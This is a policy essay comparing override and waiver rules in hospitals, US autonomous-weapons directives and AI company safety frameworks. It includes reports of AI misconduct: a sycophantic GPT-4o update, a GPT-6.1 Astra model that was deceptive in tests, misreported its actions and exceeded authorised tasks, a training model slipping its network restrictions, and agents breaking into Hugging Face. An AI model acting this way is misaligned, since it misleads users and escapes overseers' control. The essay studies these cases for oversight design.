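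Many of the reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert are promises to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, mostly saying that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Some who wrote comments thought another doctor should deal with it. Unless somebody later checks whether the clinician followed up, the override leaves the problem unresolved. The American energy department similarly accepted a recommendation from its nuclear safety board and then missed the deadlines in its own plan.

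Some of the reasons clinicians give for overrides are probably false. TechTarget describes a hospital where researchers suspected that clinicians were entering incorrect data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. At another, doctors disliked a compulsory pain assessment and completed it in the fastest way they could, even when that produced contradictory records. A safety board would have a similar problem if engineers understated a model's computing power to keep it below the level that triggers a review.

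Hospitals collect reasons partly because a note made at the time is evidence that the doctor knew of the risk and considered it. That can protect him if the patient sues, so a note meant to make him hesitate may also reassure him. Scarry made this objection to torture warrants. The antibiotic trial reduced the problem by requiring the doctor to write about the particular patient in his own words, and a blank answer left an embarrassing entry in the record. No trial described here compared typed reasons directly with reasons picked from a list, but the difference in effort could plausibly explain why typed reasons changed prescribing while lists so often produce boilerplate.

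### From doctors to a president

The Philadelphia block worked by using up the time of busy clinicians. A president has aides to fill in forms for him, so inconvenience would hardly affect him. But for presidents as for clinicians, the burden attached to an override matters a great deal, even when they remain free to accept it. For a president, that burden would have to be political or include something his staff cannot do for him, such as answering the board's questions in person.

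Hospitals also have more cases to learn from. The Philadelphia researchers learned within about six months, from fewer than 200 alerts, that their block was causing delays, and they could stop it. A government AI project might produce five refusals in a presidency, too few to show whether the board is too strict or the president too careless. Each refusal would matter far more than a prescription, so the president would probably read it, whatever he then decided.

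But the president could still stop paying attention to the board if it was wrong, or seemed to be. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would often refuse because the evidence was incomplete, without having found a particular danger. To a president, those refusals might look like the allergy warnings that doctors rightly override. The board could reduce this risk by stating whether it had found a danger or lacked evidence. "We found that the model evades its controls" calls for a different response from "the tests are unfinished", and a president who receives both on the same form may learn to ignore both.

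The doctors in the antibiotic trial shared professional standards, and colleagues who knew those standards could read the reasons they wrote. A president has no such colleagues; his predecessors are the closest he has to peers, and many readers will judge his reasons by whether they already support him. Congressional committees with expert staff would be a closer substitute for those colleagues, provided they could see the order.

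The largest difference from a presidential override is that the doctors' question usually had a known answer. Reviewers judging whether overrides were appropriate agreed closely, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts on advanced AI would probably agree much less about a disputed training run, which affects both the deterrent and any later review. A doctor who wants to give an antibiotic for a cold has no respectable reason to type, so he often drops the idea. A duty to give reasons might likewise stop a president who wants a model finished before an election. It would be much less likely to stop a president with a frightening intelligence report, because he could cite the report even if it was wrong.

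## Waivers in US rules on autonomous weapons and government AI

The US Defense Department already has something like an overridable veto over one kind of AI. Under Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, three senior officials must approve certain weapons that choose their own targets before the department develops or uses them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive their review. Like the antibiotic trial, the directive puts the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. In September 2026 the department did the reverse in a separate order on defences against drones, which requires officials who refuse a request to explain why.

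### Which weapons need the review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier is semi-autonomous, so it does not need the senior review.

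Some autonomous weapons don't need it either:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines. A government AGI project might well build a model that could break into an enemy's computer network on its own, and the directive would not require a review for that use.

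For everything else, approval comes in two stages.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design lets commanders exercise human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets; there are plans for realistic testing |
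| Before fielding | The undersecretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions; someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures; engineers can reprogram it quickly; lawyers have reviewed it |

All three must approve, so any one of them can stop a weapon. If the review does not end in approval, the instruction in the directive's flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system." A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. This rule is useful for software, which engineers can change every week, but someone still has to decide which changes are substantial.

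The reviewers are much less independent than the board Hastings-Woodhouse describes. They all belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the undersecretary who helps decide whether to field it is also in charge of acquiring weapons. Mulloy was in a similar position when he judged whether his own boosters could fly.

### A waiver for "urgent military need"

The directive's one sentence on the waiver allows any of the three undersecretaries or the vice chairman to ask the deputy secretary to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

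That sentence omits almost everything an override clause needs, including a definition of urgency, a requirement for written reasons, an expiry date and a duty for the deputy secretary to inform anyone. Because a single official can request the waiver, a reviewer whose two colleagues have refused a weapon can go to the deputy secretary alone, and a waiver would then override their refusal. The official can also ask before the review has started, when the deputy secretary has no objection to answer.

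The waiver covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive would still require realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon with a waiver would lose the check by three senior officials that all this had been done properly. NASA engineers also kept testing and analysing the O-rings while the waivers were in force, and the failure was in who examined the results and how sceptically.

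Outsiders can't tell how often, if ever, the department has used the review or the waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes both but names no weapon that has gone through either. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them.

### Congress learns afterwards

Congress has used its last three annual defence acts to find out more.

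| Defence act for fiscal year | What the department must tell Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | A full report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Any waiver of the directive, with its rationale, the system concerned and how long it will last | Within 30 days after the waiver |

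The last of these, now 10 U.S.C. 130g, adds several things the directive left out. The department has to give a reason for a waiver and state its duration, which makes an open-ended waiver harder to issue unnoticed. Committee staff can also count the waivers and compare their wording for signs that they have become routine.

The law lets a waiver take effect before Congress hears of it. If the deputy secretary signed a waiver on 1 March, soldiers could be using the weapon on 2 March, and the committees might not hear of it until 31 March. If the law instead required thirty days' notice before a waiver took effect, members could use that time to question the deputy secretary, ask what the reviewers had thought and threaten to withhold money. The Jerusalem embassy law requires advance notice, though moving the embassy was not urgent.

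There is a serious argument for letting the department notify Congress after it grants a waiver. Waivers are for urgent cases, and if an enemy has begun using a weapon that only an autonomous system can stop, people could die during thirty days of consultation. But that urgency doesn't justify making Congress wait up to thirty days for the reasons behind a decision the deputy secretary has already made. The law could require the department to send the notice on the day he signs, without delaying the waiver.

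Notifying Congress after a waiver is also less useful when the decision is hard to reverse. If a weapon has been in service for a month, Congress can still cut off its funding and the department can withdraw it. A mistaken decision to let an AI model work on its own successor would be harder to recover from, because the model might have finished by the time the committees read the notice. An override clause for a safety board should therefore require notice and a waiting period before a decision that the government cannot reverse takes effect. For a decision that it can reverse, notice on the same day might be enough.

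The effect of a waiver notice depends on who controls the committees that receive it, as well as on its date. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over the committees on 3 January. *Defense Readout* (2026), a monthly briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Representative Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, said his party's top priority there would be oversight, including more public testimony from senior officials. A waiver notice that a friendly committee might have filed away in October could lead to a hearing in February.

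The reporting law covers waivers of a directive that the department itself can rewrite, a weakness that a more active committee chair could not fix. If a new version dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report. Congress would receive a single notice of the change, up to thirty days after it happened.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year from then on (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He gave few instructions about its content. The update had to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it had to fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He mentioned neither the senior review nor the waiver, so the department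 could keep, loosen or abolish either and claim to have followed his order.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force, and no replacement appears to have been published since. The department has probably missed the deadline, though it could have told the defence committees about a new version without announcing it publicly. Until a new text appears, the review and the waiver presumably remain as they were in 2023.

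People who know the directive well disagree about how much a rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what changes he was considering, and told reporters that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, which it has obvious reasons to want. He still thought Congress should make human judgement about the use of force a legal requirement.

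A department official told the same outlet that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. The Congressional Research Service explains that American policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets with no further human action, and that "human judgment over the use of force" can mean a person's earlier decision about how, when and where to use the weapon. "In the loop" normally describes semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from the senior review. If officials describe the rule this loosely in public, outsiders will find it hard to notice when they change it.

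A rewrite could also leave the review itself unchanged but narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon, so that fewer weapons need approval. A department with a narrow enough definition would not need a waiver for its weapons, just as the administration that left Saudi Arabia off the child soldiers list did not need a waiver for that country. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the present definitions instead of replacing them.

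### Waivers for suppliers and for civilian AI

The same memorandum has its own waiver rule, which the White House drafted much more carefully than the one in the directive. It concerns companies that sell AI to the military and intelligence agencies. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

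An agency that needs such a supplier to protect national security can keep it by granting an exception of up to one year. Within 30 days of granting the exception, the agency head must report it in writing to the president's science and technology adviser and national security adviser. The agency head must do this "without designee", meaning they cannot delegate the task.

Those two words address a problem that recurs in several of the earlier cases. A subordinate signed the energy secretary's refusal of the tritium recommendation, and Trump passed the child soldiers decision to his secretary of state. An override clause that allowed no designee would prevent both. The wording still leaves a gap because it covers the report but not the decision. A junior official could grant the exception under a process the agency head had set up, and the head would then have to report someone else's decision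 in his own name. That would probably make him ask about the exception before it was granted. The memorandum also doesn't specify whether an agency can renew an exception when the year is up.

The only required readers of the report work for the president. That makes sense if the aim is to let the White House control its own agencies, but it would be useless in a clause meant to restrain the White House, because a president who had to justify an override to his national security adviser could dismiss that adviser.

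An agency head must personally justify continuing to work with a company that has put limits on the government's use of its product. The deputy secretary has no comparable duty when he lets a weapon skip its safety review, apart from the notice that Congress requires. The administration would reply, reasonably, that a supplier who can switch off a system in the middle of a battle endangers soldiers. But the rule for agency heads shows that the White House can write a demanding waiver rule when it wants officials to hesitate.

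The memorandum also called for a new policy on AI in national security systems, consistent where appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget. Those rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and follow other minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular application, but only after determining in writing, from an assessment of that system's risks, that following the practice would make people less safe overall or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations.

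The first of those grounds is a good one to include in a safety rule. The Philadelphia trial showed that a safeguard can itself hurt people, and an official who has evidence of this should be able to present it and get a waiver. The second ground is much closer to "urgent military need", since almost any manager can call a delay unacceptable. Even so, the officer has to write about one specific system and its risks, which Directive 3000.09 does not require of the deputy secretary of defence.

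### Making the person who refuses explain

Hegseth signed the order on drone defences on 28 September 2026. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and commanders needed several approvals to get equipment to bring them down. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Hegseth told officials to treat a delay in handling requests for this equipment as an operational risk.

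Under the order, an official who turns down a request must send an explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's drone defences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes this as a signed explanation. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be the department's own announcement, mentions a documented rationale but no signature. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

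A corrected version, issued on 5 November, removed references to a deputy general counsel for drone programmes and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead. It kept the duty to explain a refusal. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, it tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

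This reverses an override clause. Hegseth wants reviewers to hesitate before refusing, so he requires written reasons from them instead of from the person who wants to go ahead. It will probably work, for the same reason that the antibiotic trial did. If doctors had needed to justify each refusal to prescribe, they would probably have prescribed more.

For example, suppose a reviewer scores her worry about each request from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and thinks it right to refuse anything above 50. If each refusal requires an awkward explanation, and avoiding that explanation is worth 15 points of worry to her, she will refuse only requests above 65. Her refusals fall from 50% of requests to 35%, because she now approves those between 50 and 65 even though she thinks she should refuse them. If approving a request required an equally awkward explanation, the two burdens would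 cancel out and she would go back to refusing half.

Whether the drop is good or bad depends on where she started. If she had been too cautious and 65 was the right threshold, the order has corrected her. Anyone who has waited months for a permit will find that plausible. But the order puts as much pressure on a careful reviewer as on a timid one, and it sends her explanation to people whose opinion she already knows. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Lerner and Tetlock found that people shift towards the views of an audience when they know what those views are.

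A safety board could usefully copy parts of the order. An official who doesn't answer is hard to hold to account, as the nuclear board found when Energy Secretary Wright ignored its letter. The 30-day rule brings a failure to answer to a senior official's attention without treating it as approval. Requiring reasons for a refusal is also useful, because engineers learn what to fix, and a board that had to publish its reasons would find it harder to refuse out of vague unease. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could give written reasons every time it refused a training run. But if only the board has to give written reasons, the president can override it with less effort than it took to object.

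### The case for speed and the case against it

The Pentagon argues that waiting is dangerous. Hegseth calls small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time", and a base still waiting for permission to use a radio frequency has no defence when a drone arrives. The order is also more cautious than its rhetoric suggests. It concerns equipment for defence, lets officials give temporary approvals where tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, and forbids a service from repeating a safety review only when another service has already done one for the same system and use. It does not change the rules on using the equipment.

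On AI in general, the White House says in NSPM-11 that competitors are already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that military planners revised the doctrine on choosing targets in April, without publishing it, and wrote that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". They also warned of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

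But the evidence of delay supports less than some officials conclude from it. Hegseth's order lists four bottlenecks: radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews, legal reviews and permission to connect equipment to networks. It doesn't list the senior review under Directive 3000.09, and supervised weapons that protect a base from sudden drone attacks are exempt from that review anyway. So the order is no evidence that the three officials have caused delays.

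Critics worry most that haste weakens human judgement. At a hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." An operator who gets a stream of targets from an AI system may have neither the time nor the information to reject one. The directive's senior review largely does not cover this problem, because it applies to autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets to a person is not one. Doctors who get dozens of alerts a day face the same problem, but clicking through targets has much worse consequences.

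Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex AI system made a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said that the military has limited ability to find out whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. If she is right, a signed waiver is less useful, because it shows which official approved the weapon, but nobody can hold that official responsible for a death without establishing that the weapon caused it.

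An October report from Congress's auditors gives some idea of what happens outside the senior review. They asked officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the department adopted in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four officials reported that their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the principles come from a memo that the director of the auditors' review said is "not a department instruction". Officials can therefore ignore them without a waiver and leave no record, whereas even a lax waiver rule would produce one.

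Staffing may matter as much as the wording of the rules. The office that teaches the department about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights in NSPM-11. One way to check that charge is to see whether the government funds staff for the testing and oversight the memorandum promises.

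The pressure for speed is still growing. Hegseth plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target start date of October 2027. Creating such a command takes an act of Congress. But according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the two officials in charge wrote on 30 November that if legislation is not forthcoming, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A president waiting for Congress to set up a safety board might reason the same way and start the project without the board.

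### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make the rules on autonomous weapons harder to rewrite by putting them in the defence bill for 2027. The version that a Senate committee approved in June would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS. The bill does not define what level of judgement is appropriate, so this phrase from the directive would become law but remain vague.

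The bill's prospects were poor in mid-November. The House had passed its version 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate had failed to open debate a week before the House vote and had not returned to the bill. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig notes that if Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and the new Democratic majorities start again.

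Starting again would let them address the weakness in the waiver law. The provisions NOTUS describes concern testing, incidents and human judgement. If Congress also wrote the senior review into the statute, the department could no longer avoid reporting its waivers by abolishing the review.

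## Safety boards inside AI companies

The chief executive of an AI company often needs nobody's permission to release a model that the company's safety experts oppose, whereas an undersecretary who wants an autonomous weapon to skip its senior review must ask the deputy secretary of defence. The leading AI developers wrote their own safety procedures and can rewrite them, but these procedures are still the closest working example of how experts, executives and directors share decisions about advanced AI.

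### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical.

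| Stage | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Staff | Report test results that indicate whether the model has reached a threshold |
| Safeguards Report | Staff | Describe the protections, how well they work and the risk that remains |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes |
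| Decision | The chief executive or someone he designates | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Oversight | The board's Safety and Security Committee, and the full board | The committee can review the decision and demand reports; the board can reverse it |

The Safety Advisory Group consists of senior OpenAI staff. The chief executive, or the person he designates, appoints its members and chair to renewable one-year terms. He can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", according to the framework. Its objection is therefore little more than advice, and it comes from people who depend on him for their positions. OpenAI did not name the members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

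OpenAI's board has much more power over the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left its safety committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. A year later the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this concession the most important. Delaware's terms also recognise the safety committee's power to halt a release.

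But the framework does not make the chief executive wait for the committee before he releases a model. The directors can reverse his decision only if they learn of a problem in time and understand it well enough to act. The OpenAI Foundation says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has recently joined its board, which gives the directors some technical help. Bret Taylor, who chairs both that board and the company's, expects Christiano to strengthen the committee's work.

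### What OpenAI has to write down

OpenAI must keep a record of the reports sent to the advisory group and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, the company publishes what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead. It also describes the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It can shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

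If the chief executive rejects the safety group's advice, OpenAI's framework does not require him to disclose that he did or explain why. The public might therefore not learn that the company's safety experts had opposed a model's release, even from a full account of why OpenAI released it. An employee could find out, and could then complain internally if the company had broken its own rules.

OpenAI adopted its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A president who overrode a safety board could be required to do the same. If he allowed a training run because of a rival's progress, for example, his order could state what new intelligence about the rival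 would end the permission.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new framework. Under the old one, OpenAI had said it would not release anything above "medium" risk.

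A president would probably want a similar exception for foreign rivals. OpenAI can buy access to a competitor's product and test it, but a president would usually have to rely on intelligence about a model he could not examine. He would also find it harder to show the public that the condition had been met.

### The first model at the Critical level

The framework has one rule that looks like a hard stop. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

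OpenAI first had to apply this rule in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might have Critical cyber abilities. It slowed work on Astra and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

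OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, while much of the rest waited for staff to move it into safer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

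The rule probably helped, since OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays". But OpenAI wrote the new security requirements after the model had triggered the rule, and it also decided when the work met them. By 3 September it had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and had begun releasing the model. Lawrence Mulloy likewise could both impose and lift a launch constraint at NASA.

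In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became this capable. In August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and the 2025 version appears to be the latest. That month it also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement may work just as well, but outsiders now know less about who prepares the evidence for the advisory group.

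### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, went further than OpenAI's rules. The company pledged to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior colleague, jointly decided whether safeguards were adequate. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

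Requiring two people to agree is a modest improvement on letting one decide. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, so he understood the technology very well but had a personal interest in its success.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its new policy relies on public plans for improving safety and published reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Kaplan told Time magazine that one company's promises made little sense while its rivals were racing ahead.

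This is a serious argument, and a president could make it about China almost word for word. But the policy change removes the pledge in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's leaders also did not have to override anyone. They changed the policy in advance, so they will never have to explain why they kept training a particular model that the old rule would have stopped.

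The change did not end pauses at Anthropic. In mid-August 2026, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training after incidents of its own, and that METR, an independent AI evaluation group, would carry out a review.

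Some people in the industry credited both companies' pauses to an open letter that both endorsed, which asked the government to help build a way of slowing AI development. One commentator, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time the companies should pause "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". The timing supports his suggestion that these pauses were reactive. Both companies paused within weeks of embarrassing security failures, although one had a written duty to halt and the other had just abandoned one, so the failures may have mattered more than the rules.

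### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model agree with people far too readily. OpenAI later admitted that the new version could also reinforce users' doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts.

A week later, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so their comments were almost the only warning it had. It released the update because the other results were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision.

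The company heard the testers' warning and released the model anyway, but this was an override in a loose sense, because the testers could only advise. The post uses "we" when describing the decision and does not name who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the update would not normally have gone to the Safety Advisory Group, because the framework covers small updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable.

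The decision was easier to defend at the time than it seems now. Testers must often have vague worries that come to nothing, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But a procedure that accepts only measured problems will miss any problem nobody has thought to measure. Members of an AI safety board might likewise distrust a model for reasons they could not quantify, and a president with good test scores would find them easy to overrule.

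Users noticed the flattery almost immediately, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could block a release even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. The company also planned to let some users try updates early and to announce even small changes.

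So a bad override strengthened the people who had objected, partly because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and many of them posted the model's worst answers online. The mistake was also easy to undo, since OpenAI could restore the old model within days.

### A test in India without the board's approval

Leaders bypass a safety board when they go ahead without giving it the chance to object. This differs from an override, where the board objects and leaders proceed anyway, and from a waiver, where someone with authority allows them to skip the review.

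In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of their most powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that some tests had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

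OpenAI's directors also learned of the test by accident. According to Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned the test.

An override at least produces a decision that someone can question. Microsoft ran the Indian test before there was any such decision, so the board could only judge it afterwards. Refusing approval then would have meant accusing a partner of breaking the rules. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

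The people responsible may not have meant to evade anything. In a large company, a team can start a small test without realising it needs approval, especially if the board belongs partly to another firm. A government project would have the same problem with its contractors and with other agencies that borrow its models. The safety board could catch some cases by checking computer logs for training runs and tests it never approved. The law could also require a report to Congress on each one, as it would for an override. Without that requirement, a president who dislikes signing override orders would have a reason not to look closely at what his contractors were doing.

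### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

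Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off behind these results. OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on difficult tasks, but it also had to keep a more persistent model from taking unsafe or unauthorised steps.

It isn't clear who made the decision. The press accounts rely on Jain and do not say whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, whether Altman had wanted to release the model, or whether the directors were involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back and explained that the advisory group may review such decisions and the board's committee oversees them. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated had the final say.

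If Altman saw the results and agreed with his safety staff, the episode does not show whether their objection could have stopped a leader who wanted to go ahead. It is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders will delay a product when the company's own tests go badly. Deception is not one of the three dangers that have thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, so the decision fits better with the launch rules that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update. No published account makes that connection, but GPT-6.1 Astra had the kind of fault that those rules were meant to catch.

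The delay also hurt OpenAI less than abandoning a model might suggest. The previous Astra was still on sale, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's claims about the new model in that report concern efficiency and professional work, and they don't settle whether it is more honest than the rejected one.

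A separate incident on 20 September tested how quickly OpenAI's staff could stop a model. A research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts. Staff should pause the activity if they could not show within that time that the alert was false.

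That August rule is a good one because work stops unless somebody can justify continuing it. In September, though, the people or the equipment apparently could not act fast enough. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company has since built a control room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

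### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

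1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

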